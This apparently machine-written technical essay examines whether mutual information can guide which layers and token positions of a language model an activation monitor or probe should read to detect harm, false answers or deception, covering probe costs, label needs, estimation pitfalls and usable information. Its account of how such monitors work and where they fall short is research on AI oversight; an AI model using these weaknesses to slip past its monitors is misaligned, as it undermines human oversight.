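# Mutual information for choosing which AI internals to monitor, and whether it can be estimated reliably

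## What a monitoring sensor is and what mutual information measures

Activation monitoring means watching an AI model by reading the numbers it computes internally, as well as its input and output text. Developers use it to detect things like harmful requests, false answers and deception. A large language model computes far more of these numbers than a monitor usually reads, so developers have to choose which ones to read. One proposed rule, from information theory (the mathematical study of uncertainty and communication), is to choose the numbers that have the most mutual information with the thing to be detected. Mutual information is the average amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It has an exact definition and some convenient theorems, but it is reputed to be hard to estimate from data when the quantities have many dimensions, and a language model's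 internal state has thousands.

### Layers, the residual stream and probes

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token position, it keeps a vector called the residual stream, which it updates layer by layer. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) gives 32 layers and a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide as typical dimensions for a model on the LLaMA design. In each layer, the attention sublayer brings in information from earlier positions, and then the feed-forward or MLP sublayer, whose units are the neurons, transforms each position's vector separately. Both sublayers add their output to the residual stream instead of overwriting it, so much of what the stream holds after layer 14 is still there after layer 15. A position can't draw on later positions,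 so only the last one has access to the whole input, which makes it a natural place for a sensor to read.

An activation is any number or vector that the network computes as it runs, and a sensor is a fixed choice of which activations to read. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes an open-source library for running monitors on live models. In the library's configuration files, the user names a layer, a type of activation (such as the residual stream or the output of an MLP sublayer) and a token position (such as the last token of the prompt or every generated token). A sensor can also be a handful of neurons or a learned feature, which is a direction in activation space found by a separate training procedure.

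A probe turns the reading into a classification. The simplest kind multiplies the activation vector $x$ by a vector of weights $w$, adds a constant $b$ and applies the sigmoid function to get a probability, $\sigma(w \cdot x + b)$. Training on labelled examples sets $w$ and $b$ without changing the language model. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) read one layer from the middle of Google's model at every token, and their baseline probe averages the linear scores over the tokens. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) considers six ways to combine token positions, including taking the maximum over tokens and using only the last token.

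A monitoring sensor could read many different values inside a model. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) counts 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers across all layers at each token position. A 1,000-token prompt therefore produces about 131 million numbers.

At present, developers mostly choose which internals to monitor by trial. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) fits a simple probe at each of 32 layers and keeps the earliest layer with the highest cross-validated AUROC. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026) tests all 64 combinations of 32 layers and two token positions, with 200 examples per condition, and reports the best one. A rule based on mutual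 information has to be compared with sweeps like these.

### What limits the number of sensors

Reading one more layer while the model runs takes almost no extra time, because the model computes that layer anyway. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) timed the capture of one layer in a 7-billion-parameter model. With one request at a time, the added delay was too small to measure against a forward pass of about 26 milliseconds. With eight requests at once, it was 0.067%. The captured data took up 4 to 41 mebibytes, depending on the length of the input. A linear probe also needs little computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), an account of Anthropic's safeguards for its Claude models, estimates that probing every layer of a mid-sized model takes some hundreds of thousands of operations per token. Running even a small separate language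 model as the monitor takes about 8 billion.

Probes need most of their computation and storage during training. At two bytes per number, the activations of 10,000 prompts of 1,000 tokens each fill about 82 gigabytes for one layer of the Llama model above and 2.6 terabytes for all 32. Kramár and colleagues advise storing activations on disk if the probe reads a single layer. They note that Anthropic's team, whose probes read many layers, recommends recomputing the activations during training. Kramár and colleagues also found that training on long inputs took more than ten times the resources.

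Latency matters when a probe is bigger than a dot product. Using a small language model on a laptop processor, Khatri measured about 160 microseconds per activation for a small neural-network probe. Eight of these probes added 1.28 milliseconds per token, or 2.7% of a generation step. A generation step is much shorter on a graphics processor, so the same work would take up a larger share of it, though Khatri did not measure this.

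Labelled data is the limit that most directly affects the choice of sensors. A flat boundary in $d$ dimensions can split $d+1$ points into any two groups, unless the points happen to be specially arranged. A linear probe on a single 4,096-number vector can therefore fit 200 examples perfectly even if the labels are random, and each further layer adds another 4,096 weights. Held-out examples expose this overfitting, but they also have to be labelled, as do the examples used to set the alarm threshold. Gao calculates that guaranteeing a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, with 95% confidence, takes at least 59 independent negative cases, all kept apart from the training data. One benchmark of web-browsing agents had only 23, and no usable threshold existed.

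Small test sets also make sensors harder to compare. Khatri trained toxicity probes at five layers of GPT-2 on 1,400 comments and tested them on 300. The first layer was the weakest, with an AUROC of 0.816. The other four scored between 0.838 and 0.854, a spread within the sampling error of about 0.02, so the experiment could not identify the best layer.

A developer with plenty of labels may do better to monitor every layer than to select a few. Cunningham and colleagues use every layer by default, and in their tests probes on fewer layers let more attacks through. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports the same pattern in six models for probes that predict whether a question requires an external tool. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.927 with all layers, 0.894 with the middle layer and 0.880 with the last. Using every layer is therefore another baseline for a selection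 rule, which is most likely to help when labels or storage are limited.

### Entropy and mutual information

Let $Y$ be the target, for example whether an answer is false. Its entropy measures how uncertain it is before anyone looks at a sensor:

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\,\log_2 p(y).$$

Mutual information is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2 and in nats when they are natural. One nat is about 1.44 bits. A yes-or-no target has at most 1 bit of entropy, which it reaches when both outcomes are equally likely. If only 1% of answers are false, the entropy is 0.08 bits.

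Now let $X$ be a sensor reading. The conditional entropy $H(Y \mid X)$ is the uncertainty about $Y$ that remains once $X$ is known, averaged over the readings in proportion to how often they occur. Mutual information is the difference:

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}.$$

Mutual information is symmetric in $X$ and $Y$, never negative, and zero exactly when the two are independent. For continuous activations, the sum over $x$ in its definition becomes an integral.

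In a hypothetical example, a developer checks 1,000 answers by hand and finds that 200 are false. A sensor reads either high or low.

| | Sensor high | Sensor low | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer false | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Answer true | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 240 | 760 | 1,000 |

Before the reading, the chance of a false answer is 0.2, and the entropy is $-0.2\log_2 0.2 - 0.8\log_2 0.8 = 0.722$ bits. After a high reading, the chance is 160/240, or two in three, and the entropy is 0.918 bits. After a low reading, it is 40/760, or one in nineteen, and the entropy is 0.297 bits. The average entropy after a reading, weighted by how often each reading occurs, is $0.24 \times 0.918 + 0.76 \times 0.297 = 0.446$ bits. The mutual information between the sensor and the target is therefore $0.722 - 0.446 \approx 0.275$ bits (calculated from unrounded values), or 38% of the original uncertainty.

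A high reading leaves the developer *more* uncertain than before, because it moves the probability from one in five closer to one in two. All of the reduction in uncertainty comes from the low readings. Mutual information averages over both, so it may not be the right measure for a monitor that acts only on high readings.

Mutual information also depends on how common the target is. Suppose the sensor still reads high for 80% of false answers and 10% of true ones, but only 1% of answers are false. Its AUROC stays at 0.85, while its mutual information falls from 0.275 to 0.019 bits. Mutual information can therefore be used to compare sensors on the same dataset, but not across datasets with different base rates.

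### Several sensors, and computing on a sensor

Once a monitor already reads a sensor $X_1$, what matters about a candidate $X_2$ is what it would add. The conditional mutual information is

$$I(X_2;Y \mid X_1) = H(Y \mid X_1) - H(Y \mid X_1, X_2),$$

and the chain rule says that the contributions add up:

$$I(X_1, X_2;Y) = I(X_1;Y) + I(X_2;Y \mid X_1).$$

An exact copy of the sensor in the table would score 0.275 bits by itself but add no information to the original. Neighbouring layers also partly repeat each other, because each layer only adds to the stream it receives. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) reads only every second layer for that reason. Sensors can also be informative only in combination. If two sensors behave like independent fair coins and the target is positive exactly when they disagree, neither sensor alone gives any information about the target, but together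 they determine it completely. Ranking sensors one by one and keeping the top few can therefore select redundant sensors or miss ones that are useful only together.

Mutual information does not change under an invertible transformation of the sensor's reading, so rescaling a neuron or rotating the whole residual stream leaves $I(X;Y)$ the same. Variance and the entropy of a continuous variable can change. For example, multiplying an activation by ten raises its entropy by $\log_2 10$, about 3.3 bits, without making it more informative about $Y$. The units of an activation are partly arbitrary, since later weights can undo a rescaling, so a score that does not depend on them is attractive.

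A non-invertible transformation can reduce mutual information but cannot increase it. By the data processing inequality, if $Z$ depends on $Y$ only through $X$, then $I(Z;Y) \le I(X;Y)$. A probe computes its output from the activations, so that output cannot contain more information about the target than the activations do.

The same theorem applies to monitoring as a whole, because a network computes its activations from its input. Gao's proposition is that if $O$ is everything that went into the model and $A$ is an activation that the model computes from it deterministically, then $I(Y;A \mid O) = 0$. Given the full input, the activation adds no information about any target $Y$. Yet in Gao's own experiment on recognising high-stakes requests, adding activations to a word-based classifier raised the share of cases it caught from 38% to 64%, at a threshold set for at most 5% false alarms.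 The two results are compatible because exact mutual information measures what an observer with no computational limits could extract. The text already contained the information, but the word-based classifier could not extract it, and the network had done part of the processing. For this reason, *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) records usable information, the part that a stated family of predictors can extract, when it compares layers.

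### Where the criterion came from

The idea of placing sensors by mutual information predates neural-network monitoring and comes from spatial statistics, where the sensors were physical instruments. *Near-Optimal Sensor Placements in Gaussian Processes* (Guestrin, Krause and Singh, 2005) and the longer journal version under the same title (Krause, Singh and Guestrin, 2008) made it widely usable. One of their test cases was a network of 54 temperature sensors in a laboratory in Berkeley.

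The common practice had been to put each new sensor where the reading was most uncertain given the sensors already in place, meaning where entropy or variance was highest. This rule is derived from the goal of minimising the uncertainty left at the locations without sensors. Let $V$ be the set of all locations and $A$ the chosen ones. The remaining uncertainty is $H(X_{V \setminus A} \mid X_A)$, which equals $H(X_V) - H(X_A)$. Since $H(X_V)$ is fixed, minimising this uncertainty means maximising $H(X_A)$, the entropy of the chosen sensors. But the locations whose readings are hardest to predict from one another tend to be those farthest apart, so the rule pushes sensors out to the edges of the room. A thermometer gives information about the air around it, so placing it against a wall wastes part of the area it could cover.

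Krause and colleagues credit the alternative to Caselton and Zidek, who proposed in 1984 to maximise

$$I(X_A; X_{V \setminus A}) = H(X_{V \setminus A}) - H(X_{V \setminus A} \mid X_A),$$

the amount by which the chosen instruments reduce uncertainty about the places without instruments. On the temperature data this put sensors in central positions. The difference between the two rules is easiest to see with a broken thermometer that outputs random numbers. Its readings vary a great deal, so the highest-entropy rule favours it, but its mutual information with every other location is zero. Finding the best set exactly is computationally intractable in general, and the 2008 paper's practical method is a greedy one, adding one sensor at a time with a guarantee on the result.

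Krause and colleagues report that Caselton, Zidek and others later argued against the criterion for cases where the instrumented sites account for much of the total uncertainty. Another objection was that the score requires an accurate model of the joint distribution of all the readings. Krause and colleagues replied that such models had improved, and that mutual information beat entropy in several practical placement problems. The reply is reasonable for temperatures. Krause and colleagues assumed a joint Gaussian distribution, so the score can be computed in closed form from the covariances. There are 1,485 covariances for 54 sites, compared with 8.6 billion for the 131,072 activations in one reading of the Llama model.

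The method is still in use for physical networks. Crowley, Tait and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Sensor Placement for Large Sewer Networks*, applied it to two real sewer systems with 479 and 1,020 nodes. In most cases, their placements predicted the unmonitored points better than placements chosen by other heuristics. They also point out that the number of possible placements grows fast, since there are $n!/(k!(n-k)!)$ ways to choose $k$ sites out of $n$. Even the 64-cell grid of layers and positions described earlier contains 635,376 sets of four.

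### Two scores under one name

Caselton and Zidek maximised the mutual information between the sensors and the unobserved readings, $I(X_A;X_{V \setminus A})$. We call this the vector score, and use the same name when some other high-dimensional vector replaces the unobserved readings. For a deception monitor, the natural score is the mutual information between the sensors and a label, $I(X_A;Y)$, where $Y$ is a yes-or-no target or something similarly small. We call this the label score.

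The vector score makes sense for thermometers because the operator wants to know the temperature at the places without instruments. In a neural network, the developer rarely cares about the unread activations themselves and could easily read them if needed. The vector score also does not depend on the target. A feature that is active only when the model is deceiving someone, and is statistically independent of everything else in the network, would have a vector score of zero even though it is the one sensor the developer needs. A sensor that tracks the language of the prompt might predict thousands of other activations but be useless for detecting deception. The vector score is more suitable when there are no labels, or when the developer does not yet know what to look for and wants a sample that represents the rest of the activations.

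Mutual information is not always the best criterion, even for choosing a few variables that predict the rest. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026) applied the sensor-placement criteria to choosing a few AI benchmarks from which to predict a model's scores on the others. Across eleven tables of results, objectives that directly measured how well the chosen benchmarks covered the rest predicted best wherever the correlations could be estimated. Mutual information did worse because it favoured benchmarks that were easy to predict from the others, though the aim was to find good predictors.

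Both scores appear in work on language models. *TELL-TALE* (2025) uses a label score between each layer's activations and the answer to a question, and finds layers where it drops sharply. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses a label score between the residual stream and a word's frequency band. *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2026) instead measures mutual information between pairs of layers in a mixture-of-experts model, using each layer's choice of which few of its many sub-networks process each token. As in the vector score, both variables are internal to the network, but here they are discrete, so mutual information is estimated by counting how often each pair of choices occurs. Counting does not work for activation vectors, because a vector of 4,096 continuous values practically never repeats.

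How hard mutual information is to estimate depends on which score is used. The label score cannot exceed the entropy of the label, so for a yes-or-no target it lies between 0 and 1 bit. Estimating it requires only the probability of the label given the reading, which a good probe approximates. Even for this score, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* first reduces the activations to 10 principal components, the directions in which they vary most. By the data processing inequality, this step can only lose information, and it loses whatever lies in directions of small variance, much as the highest-entropy rule missed the middle of the room.

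The vector score has no such ceiling. Two Gaussian variables with a correlation of 0.9 share $-\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1 - 0.9^2) \approx 1.2$ bits, so a hundred independent such pairs share about 120 bits. If one continuous vector exactly determines another, the score can be infinite. Estimating the score requires learning every way in which two long vectors depend on each other, including the many that have nothing to do with the target.

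## Why exact mutual information cannot rank the layers of a network

Even if a developer knew the exact mutual information between each layer and a label, ranking whole layers by it would be pointless, because the order is the same for every label. The raw input comes first, and each later layer has as much information about the label as the one before it or less.

### Why a whole layer cannot gain information

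Let $X$ be the prompt and let $T_1, T_2, \ldots, T_L$ be the full layers, each consisting of the residual stream at every token position. The network computes $T_2$ from $T_1$, so by the data processing inequality $I(T_1;Y) \ge I(T_2;Y)$. Repeating the step for every layer produces the chain that Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, used to describe networks:

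$$I(X;Y) \ge I(T_1;Y) \ge I(T_2;Y) \ge \cdots \ge I(T_L;Y).$$

Because $T_1$ completely determines $T_2$, the argument holds for any $Y$. This includes targets that the model itself causes, such as whether the answer it is about to write will be false.

In practice, the inequalities are mostly equalities. A layer loses information about the label only if it gives exactly the same activations to prompts that differ in how likely the label is. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues argue in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) that this practically never happens in a language model, because there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many vectors, so two sentences have an infinitesimal chance of sharing the same vector. They ignore rounding, but rounding matters little for a full layer, because a vector of 4,096 numbers at two bytes each can store 65,536 bits.

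The same thing happens in a finite dataset, such as the 1,000 hand-checked answers from the earlier example. If each prompt produces its own activation vector, the vector identifies the prompt and therefore the label. Estimating mutual information by counting then gives 0.722 bits, the full entropy of the label, at every layer. A network with random weights would usually get the same score.

### Information about the input, and the binning dispute

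Exact mutual information between the input and a layer's activation vector, $I(X;T_\ell)$, is no better as a score. If the input is continuous and the network adds no noise, the score is generally infinite, because each further binary digit of the activations narrows down the input a little more, without limit. *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* (Amjad and Geiger, 2018) proves this for almost every choice of weights in networks with common activation functions such as tanh (an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1). If the input can take only finitely many values, as in any dataset, the score equals the entropy of the input at every layer unless two inputs produce identical activations.

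Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby nevertheless reported that this quantity falls during training. They trained small tanh networks, at most 12 neurons wide, to classify 4,096 equally likely patterns of 12 binary inputs. To get a finite number, they divided the range from −1 to 1 into 30 equal bins, replaced each neuron's output with its bin, and counted how often each combination occurred. Over the first few hundred passes through the data, the layers gained information about the label. Over the rest of training, which was much longer, they appeared to lose information about the input. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby called this loss compression and believed it largely explained the absence of overfitting in deep learning.

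But the exact value in such a network is almost always constant at 12 bits, so the fall must have come from the binning. Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reproduced the curves and then changed the activation function to ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. The compression disappeared from the ReLU layers. They explained the difference with an exactly solvable model of one tanh neuron that receives a Gaussian input multiplied by a weight. As the weight grows, the outputs first spread over more bins and the binned information rises. With a very large weight, nearly every output is close to −1 or 1, so only the two outermost bins are in use and the binned information falls to about 1 bit. A ReLU neuron's output has no upper limit, so its positive outputs keep spreading over more bins as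 the weight grows.

Compression also failed to predict how well a network did on new data. Saxe and colleagues found that tanh networks trained on 30% of the patterns compressed and overfitted at the same time. They also found that some linear networks did well on new data without compressing.

*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) showed that the binned score was a measure of clustering. The curves flattened towards the constant value with smaller bins, but with larger bins they fell when inputs of the same class moved close together, because the inputs then occupied fewer bins. In a larger network for recognising handwritten digits, even two bins per neuron were enough to tell nearly all of 10,000 images apart, so the score barely changed at any layer. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen also found that different binnings can support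 or contradict the compression claim.

Clustering may well help a monitor, because a simple probe works best when examples with the same label lie together. But the score then depends on the bin width, so a developer can change the ranking of layers by changing the width.

Another way to get a finite value is to add random noise to the activations. Goldfeld and colleagues trained digit classifiers with Gaussian noise in every hidden layer. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 barely affected accuracy (51 errors, compared with 50 without noise), but at 0.5 the network made about 2,200 errors. Estimating the mutual information took many samples even for the small tanh network. Their worst-case theorem requires 4 billion samples to guarantee an error of about 0.8 nats, though in practice the estimates stopped changing at about 4 million.

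Noise also makes the score depend on the activation's scale. If an activation has a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ and the noise has standard deviation $\beta$, the noisy reading holds $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1 + \sigma^2/\beta^2)$ bits about the original value. With $\sigma = \beta = 1$, this is 0.5 bits. Multiplying the activation by ten without changing the noise raises the information to 3.3 bits. Mutual information was attractive partly because rescaling a neuron could not change it, but this is no longer true with fixed noise or fixed bins.

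### Single positions and small sets of neurons

The chain of inequalities applies to full layers, but most sensors read only part of one. Because of attention, the vector at one token position in layer 15 depends on layer 14's vectors at earlier positions as well as at the same position. The exact mutual information at a single position can therefore rise with depth.

For example, the last token of a chat prompt is often a formatting marker that is the same in every prompt. Before the first layer, its vector is therefore also the same (apart from any encoding of the prompt's length) and carries no information about whether a request is harmful. After attention, the vector can depend on the whole prompt, and its exact information can rise to as much as $I(X;Y)$.

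Much of that rise probably comes early. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) found that attention mixes information broadly across positions in roughly the first fifth of a model's depth, and in some models only in the first layer. In the middle layers, many attention heads put most of their weight on the first token, which contributes almost nothing to the positions that read from it. So a position could reach its maximum exact information long before the model has done much with that information.

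A subset of neurons can gain information too, because each neuron can read from the whole preceding layer. In the earlier example, the target depends on whether two fair coins differ. A neuron that reads only one coin has no information about the target, but a neuron in the next layer that computes whether the coins differ has 1 bit.

For these smaller sensors, exact mutual information can show whether a signal has arrived, but not whether it is large and clean or only a trace in the last decimal place. If a single neuron gives a different value for each of 1,000 prompts, its exact mutual information with the label on that dataset is again the label's full entropy. Rounding and the zeros of a ReLU neuron give some prompts the same value, but the number of prompts affected has little to do with how well a probe would work.

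### The case for the strongest probe

Probes seem to avoid the problem, since their accuracy plainly does vary between layers. Pimentel and colleagues argue, however, that a probe is best understood as an estimator of mutual information. The cross-entropy of a probe $q$, written $H_q(Y \mid T)$, is the average of $-\log_2$ of the probability it gave to the correct label. Then

$$H(Y) - H_q(Y \mid T) = I(T;Y) - \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid T)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid T)\big)\big],$$

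where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, so the left-hand side is a lower bound on the mutual information, and a better probe gives a tighter bound.

Many researchers preferred simple probes, because a complex one might learn the task itself instead of revealing what the model had already computed. Hewitt and Liang proposed testing for this with a control task, in which each word gets a random label that a probe can only memorise. A good probe would do well on the real task and badly on the control. Pimentel and colleagues reply that, in terms of information, learning the task is the same as finding the information in the representation, so a developer should always use the best probe available, however complex.

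The argument is valid, but it undermines the comparison between layers. If $I(T_\ell;Y)$ is the same at every full layer, any difference between the layers' probe scores comes from the KL term, which measures the probes' shortcomings. The differences shrink as the probes improve, and perfect probes would score the same at every full layer. But a developer needs to know about those shortcomings, because the monitor will have to use a real probe trained on a limited number of labels.

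Pimentel and colleagues probed BERT, an earlier language model that produces a vector for each word in context, for parts of speech in eleven languages. They compared it with fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. For each estimate they trained 50 neural-network probes and kept the best. In theory BERT's vectors cannot contain less information than fastText's, because a BERT vector determines which word it represents, and the word determines the fastText vector. In English the estimate for BERT was 0.16 bits higher than for fastText, out of a total entropy of 3.61 bits. In Turkish it was 0.13 bits lower, and it was higher in only five of the eleven languages. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the negative results to the difficulty of learning the mapping from finite data, and conclude that research on probing should find a rigorous way to define how easily information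 can be extracted.

### Usable information

One such definition had appeared in the same year. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start with a set $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors that the observer is allowed to use, such as all linear probes. Each predictor $f$ outputs a probability for every label, either from a reading $x$ or, written $\varnothing$, without one. The uncertainty that remains is the smallest average loss that any predictor in the set can achieve:

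$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[X](Y)\big], \qquad H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[\varnothing](Y)\big].$$

Usable information is the difference:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X).$$

The set must also allow a predictor to ignore its input, so that a reading can never make prediction worse. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor, the definition gives ordinary mutual information. If the target is yes-or-no and the set can output any constant probability, $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ equals $H(Y)$, and usable information cannot exceed the exact mutual information.

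Computation can increase usable information, but not exact mutual information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. An observer with unlimited computing power and the public key could recover the text, so the encrypted and plain versions have the same mutual information with any label. But a realistic text classifier can't use the encrypted version until someone decrypts it.

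We can work out a smaller version by hand. Let the label $y$ be a fair coin, 0 or 1, and let $k$ be a second, independent fair coin that serves as the key. The encrypted label $c$ is 1 if $y$ and $k$ differ and 0 if they match. Layer 1 holds $c$ and $k$, which together determine $y$, so the exact mutual information between the layer and $y$ is 1 bit. But $y$ is uncorrelated with $c$ and with $k$, so a linear probe can do no better than answer "50%" every time, and the layer's usable information for that probe is 0 bits.

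Now let layer 2 have two ReLU neurons, one computing $\max(0, c-k)$ and the other $\max(0, k-c)$. Their sum is 1 when $c$ and $k$ differ and 0 when they match, so it equals $y$.

| | Exact information | Usable by a linear probe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Layer 1 (encrypted label and key) | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Layer 2 (after decryption) | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Usable information can also fall with depth, if a later layer discards the label or mixes it up with other things. It can therefore peak in the middle of the network, whereas exact information about full layers cannot. Adding fixed noise makes mutual information depend on the units of the activations, and usable information avoids some of this dependence. If it is measured with a linear probe whose weights are unrestricted, rescaling a neuron or rotating the residual stream does not change it.

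The drawback is that the score depends on the family of probes. Suppose sensor A agrees with $y$ 80% of the time, and sensor B reads the encrypted pair. A linear probe can use 0.28 bits from A and none from B. A probe with a small hidden layer can still use only 0.28 bits from A but gets the full 1 bit from B, so the ranking reverses. Amjad and Geiger give a similar example of two networks whose outputs hold equal information about the class. A threshold of 0.5 separates the classes perfectly when applied to the first network's output but gives no information about the class when applied to the second's.

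This dependence on the probe family is awkward for someone who wants to know what a model "really" represents. It matters less in monitoring, because the developer usually knows what kind of probe the monitor will run and can use that family for the score. A developer who later replaces a linear probe with a neural network should rank the sensors again. Making the family as rich as possible does not solve the problem, because it brings back the tie between layers.

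Usable information also has a conditional form, which *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses to measure what a representation offers a given family of predictors beyond what another variable provides. This corresponds to the value of adding a sensor to those already in place.

Restricting the predictors also helps with estimation. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the estimation error that depends on the complexity of the family and, for typical families, shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of examples. In practice, a developer can estimate the score from a probe's loss on held-out data.

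### Counting the labels needed to learn

Usable information is defined by the best predictor in the family, however many examples it would take to find it. Voita and Titov's description-length probing, also from 2020, includes the cost of learning. Imagine that two people both have the activations, but only one has the labels and wants to send them using as few bits as possible. They agree on a type of probe and a training procedure. The sender transmits a first block of labels without using the activations, at 1 bit each for a yes-or-no target. Both then train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to encode the next one, retraining after each block. With blocks ending at examples $t_1 < t_2 < \cdots < t_S$, the total length is

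$$L = t_1 + \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}} -\log_2 q_i(y_j \mid x_j),$$

where $q_i$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples. A shorter total means that the probe learned to predict well from fewer labels.

Suppose probes on two layers both reach a loss of 0.1 bits per label, but one needs 100 examples to get there and the other 5,000. Assume that each probe's loss is 1 bit per label until then. Over 10,000 balanced labels, the total loss is $100 + 9{,}900 \times 0.1 = 1{,}090$ bits for the first layer and $5{,}000 + 5{,}000 \times 0.1 = 5{,}500$ bits for the second. Both layers have 0.9 bits of usable information per label, but a developer with 500 labels should choose the first.

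Description length therefore better reflects the situation of a developer with few labels, but it depends on the training procedure, the size of the dataset and its division into blocks, as well as on the family of probes. With enough data, the extra length due to learning the probe becomes a negligible share of the total, and the average length per label approaches $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$, provided that training finds the best probe in the family.

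### Scores based on similarity matrices

Some studies of layers use quantities called entropy or mutual information that they compute from the geometry of the activations. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, put the activation vectors in the rows of a matrix $Z$ and form $K = ZZ^\top$, which holds the dot product of every pair of vectors. They divide the eigenvalues of $K$ by their sum, to get shares $p_i$, and compute

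$$S = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i.$$

Each $p_i$ is the share of the vectors' total squared length that lies along one direction. The score is high when the vectors spread evenly over many directions and low when a few directions dominate. The formula looks like Shannon entropy, but the $p_i$ are not probabilities of anything the network does.

Like the vector score, this score uses no labels, so it ranks the layers the same way for every target. It can also reward noise, as the highest-entropy rule for thermometers can. The score $S$ is at most $\log N$, which is the exact mutual information between prompt and layer when $N$ different prompts produce different activations. It is therefore not an upper bound on mutual information, although Skean and colleagues suggest that it is.

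The score is also very sensitive to the length of a single vector. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens whose vectors are equally long and all at right angles. The entropy is $\log_2 100 = 6.6$ bits. If the first token's vector becomes 1,000 times longer and the other 99 stay the same, the entropy drops to about 0.002 bits, although a probe that reads the last token would give the same output.

Something close to this happens in real models. Skean and colleagues found that entropy within a prompt dips in the middle layers of models trained to predict the next token, and they interpreted this as the model filtering out information. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues trace the dip to the first token, whose vector becomes hundreds or thousands of times longer than those of other tokens. When they removed the feed-forward sublayer's contribution to that token in the first layer of an 8-billion-parameter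 Llama model, the entropy stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02 bits. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also finds that the effect starts in one layer, where the first token's vector grows abruptly and becomes nearly the same for every input.

Such scores may still be useful rules of thumb. On 32 tasks such as classifying and clustering texts, Skean and colleagues found that some middle layer nearly always beat the last one, by between 2% and 16% on average. In a 410-million-parameter model, performance across layers was strongly associated with all their measures, including entropy. However, the statistic they used for association has no sign, so it doesn't show whether to prefer high or low entropy. Their theory links higher entropy to more robust representations, but the best layers in this type of model are often near the dip.

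*The Generalization Ridge* (Chang, Deng and Chen, 2025) presents InfoRidge, a method that does include a target. It compares the last token's vector at each layer with the input embedding of the correct next token. InfoRidge scales the vectors in each of these two sets to length 1 and builds a matrix of their pairwise similarities, $\exp(-\lVert u_i - u_j \rVert^2/2)$. It then multiplies the two matrices element by element to get a third, and scales all three so that each one's eigenvalues sum to 1. Finally, it adds the eigenvalue entropies of the first two matrices and subtracts that of the third.

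The matrix score depends on distances between vectors, which do not affect exact mutual information. Suppose the method represents a balanced yes-or-no target as two vectors at right angles, and a layer also has one vector for each answer. The layer's vector determines the answer, so the mutual information is 1 bit. The matrix score is 0.81 bits if the layer's two vectors are at right angles but 0.26 bits if they are about 26 degrees apart, though a linear probe could still separate them perfectly.

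Chang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model, to continue arithmetic sequences hidden among random numbers. They measured each layer's score and the accuracy of answers read out from that layer. They did this on sequences of the type used in training and on sequences with a different modulus (the number at which the arithmetic wraps around to zero).

| Layer | Matrix score | Accuracy, same type | Accuracy, different modulus |
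| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | 0.281 | 1.0% | 40.3% |
| 10 | 0.321 | 71.9% | 53.5% |
| 11 | 0.321 | 99.9% | 40.4% |
| 12 | 0.140 | 100.0% | 38.6% |

On sequences of the training type, the last layer always gives the correct answer, so its vector must contain all the information about that answer. The fall from 0.321 to 0.140 therefore cannot be a loss of Shannon information on those sequences. The table only partly supports Chang and colleagues' interpretation of the score's peak as the point where general rules give way to memorisation. Accuracy on the different moduli also peaks at layer 10, but most of its decline comes between layers 10 and 11, where the score is level. Accuracy then falls by only 1.8 percentage points when the score drops by more than half. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates may be sensitive to the geometry of the vectors.

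## Estimating the score when the target is a yes-or-no label

For a yes-or-no target, a developer can estimate the label score without modelling the distribution of the activations. A probe outputs a probability for the label, and its average loss on examples outside its training data gives a lower bound on the mutual information. The calculation is the same for a single neuron and for a vector of 4,096 numbers, though the bound may be looser for the vector.

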